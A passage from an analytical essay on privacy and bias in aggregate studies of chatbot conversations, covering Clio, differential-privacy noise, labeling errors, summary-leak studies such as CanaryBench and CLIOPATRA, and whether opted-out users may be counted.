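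Unlike selection by users, this problem gets smaller with more data. In a sample ten times as large, the same need would appear in about 300 conversations and pass the threshold. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81, so 2.5 million would have cost about $1,200. But the software would still have to put those conversations in their own group. It might instead put 300 conversations with people whose relatives are stalking them into a much larger group about personal safety, where the summary wouldn't mention them.

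Researchers can also ask directly about something they already know to look for, as Anthropic did with requests for voting advice, but they can't ask about a need that nobody has thought of. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Noise also affects rare needs more than common ones. Suppose a company wants to protect all of a user's conversations together, and counts at most 100 from each user. The noise has to be about 100 times as large as it would be to protect a single conversation, so with ε = 1 it would usually shift a count by less than about 300 in either direction. That hardly affects a count of 50,000, but it makes a count of 30 meaningless. In Urania, noise can even make an empty group pass the size check. The system then gives the group random keywords, so the report may describe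 a need that no user had.

### Labels that outsiders can't check

Complete data don't help much if the labels are wrong. In the earlier example, the true share was 5%, but labeling errors raised the estimate to 7.4%. Consent caused an error of about the same size.

The wording of a question can also produce misleading results. Anthropic warns in its guidance to the outside teams that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The categories will then make failures look more common and more serious than they are. The standard instructions for naming groups add to this by slightly favoring names that clearly describe harmful behavior. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It removed all results from one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had made them misleading.

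Some categories are hard even for people to judge. Hicke and Tomlinson used a language model to judge whether users had completed their tasks. When two people judged a sample of WildChat conversations, they agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Many of the conversations the model marked as incomplete had no task, because the user had only said "Hi".

Someone has to read conversations to find such mistakes, and the ones that outsiders can read are mostly volunteered. Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers against human judgments of WildChat messages and published the classifiers' labels for 100,000 of those messages. Outsiders can therefore check most of the method, though OpenAI kept secret the instructions for the classifier that judged how satisfied users were. But a classifier's accuracy on WildChat may differ from its accuracy on ChatGPT. A classifier that mistakes a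 fictional breakup for a real one would make many mistakes on WildChat, where fiction is common, and fewer in most ordinary use of ChatGPT. Another could do well on WildChat but fail on some kind of private conversation that volunteers never shared.

Anthropic's outside teams couldn't read Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat first. Anthropic reports that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data, and it attributes this to WildChat's lean toward casual and creative use. Selection bias in the test data can therefore affect an aggregate study even when the study itself includes everyone.

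The company that holds the data also has some control over what outsiders see. The three teams chose their own questions and could publish unfavorable findings, but Anthropic ran the analyses and reviewed every group before handing over the results. It altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups, mainly to avoid revealing how people had got around its safeguards, and explained each change. It also published the results the teams received, so others can check the teams' arithmetic but not whether a conversation belonged in its group. For example, the Stanford team's finding that over half of the conversations involved handing consequential tasks to Claude depends on what Claude counted as consequential.

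### Leaks from summaries

Two studies from 2026 tested whether private details survive in group summaries. One of them, *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026), planted identifiable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. None appeared after Mehta published only groups of at least 25 conversations and automatically removed anything that looked like an identifier.

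This result applies mainly to carelessly designed systems, because Clio's instructions forbid quoting personal details. Mehta also searched only for exact copies and recognizable patterns such as phone numbers, so a description that identified someone in other words would have gone undetected. The protection also reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an attacker could extract private details from Clio. They used their own copy of the system and invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. They recovered the medical information they were looking for in up to 65% of cases, and the automated privacy check missed major leaks. They conclude that layers of informal protection aren't enough without a formal guarantee.

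Anthropic commissioned a team at Imperial College London to test whether users could be identified from the results of its outside research program. The team spent two weeks on the published groups and identified no users, although it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that the test assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers the kind of interference they worry about possible but impractical.

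These findings are compatible. The Imperial College test suggests that an ordinary reader of the published groups would learn nothing about a particular person, while the other study shows what a deliberate attack could do. Neither shows that anyone has extracted a real user's secrets from Clio. The obvious fixes make the analysis less complete. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will protect users better but hide more rare needs.

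### Does aggregate analysis respect a refusal?

Even if a system never leaked private information, people could still disagree about whether a company may include users who opted out of training in its statistics. Supporters can argue that these users only refused to let a model learn from their words, and a total such as "5% of conversations are emotional" doesn't contain anyone's words. Leaving these users out can also harm them. If users who discuss abuse tend to opt out, a company that excludes them will underestimate how many people need help with abuse.

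In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that when it uses Clio to analyze usage patterns, it will look only at broad patterns and will not give employees access to the original conversations. It also reserves the right to publish the results.

Few users are likely to draw this distinction, however. A person who turns off a switch about improving the company's models may want the company to leave their conversations alone entirely. Software still has to process everything they wrote for this kind of analysis, and the results may influence training. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes an explanation, evidently from someone at Anthropic, of how the company used Clio to make Claude refuse fewer requests. It looked at the topics of conversations, then paid people to write new data on those topics and generated more artificially, rather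 than training on the conversations themselves. Someone who objects to a stranger reading their messages would probably accept this, but someone who doesn't want to help build the product might not.

Users also have to trust a company to keep the different uses of such a system separate. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorized employees can trace the results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues disclosed this, and there are good reasons for it. They report, for example, that Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam. But the privacy of the research results therefore depends partly on the company's rules about who may do what, and not only on the design of the software.

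The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a company may publish a total from which nobody can identify a person. Anthropic judges its releases by three criteria from draft European guidelines: no combination of details is unique to one person, nobody can match the data to other records about the same person, and the data support no specific conclusion about an individual. But the conversations are still personal data until the software has produced the total, and the company needs a legal basis for processing them. This can be the user's consent or the company's legitimate interests, which the company has to weigh against the user's and to which users have a right to object. The rules are stricter for sensitive subjects such as health, where selection bias is most worrying.

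Mehta recommends letting people opt out of analytics separately from training. This would show whether people who refuse training also object to analytics, but it would bring back nonresponse. The effect on the sample would depend on how many people opted out of analytics and what they talk about. If most people who refuse training object only to training, the sample would still be far more complete than OpenAI's.

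A company could also limit the detailed grouping and summaries to users who allow them, and publish only a few noisy counts for those who decline, such as the number of conversations about relationships or health. In the running example, users withheld 902,500 conversations, of which 47,500 were emotional. Even with enough noise to protect someone with 100 conversations, the count of emotional conversations would usually be off by no more than about 300, which would change their estimated share by only 0.03 percentage points. Outside researchers could then weight volunteered conversations to match totals that include the people who declined.
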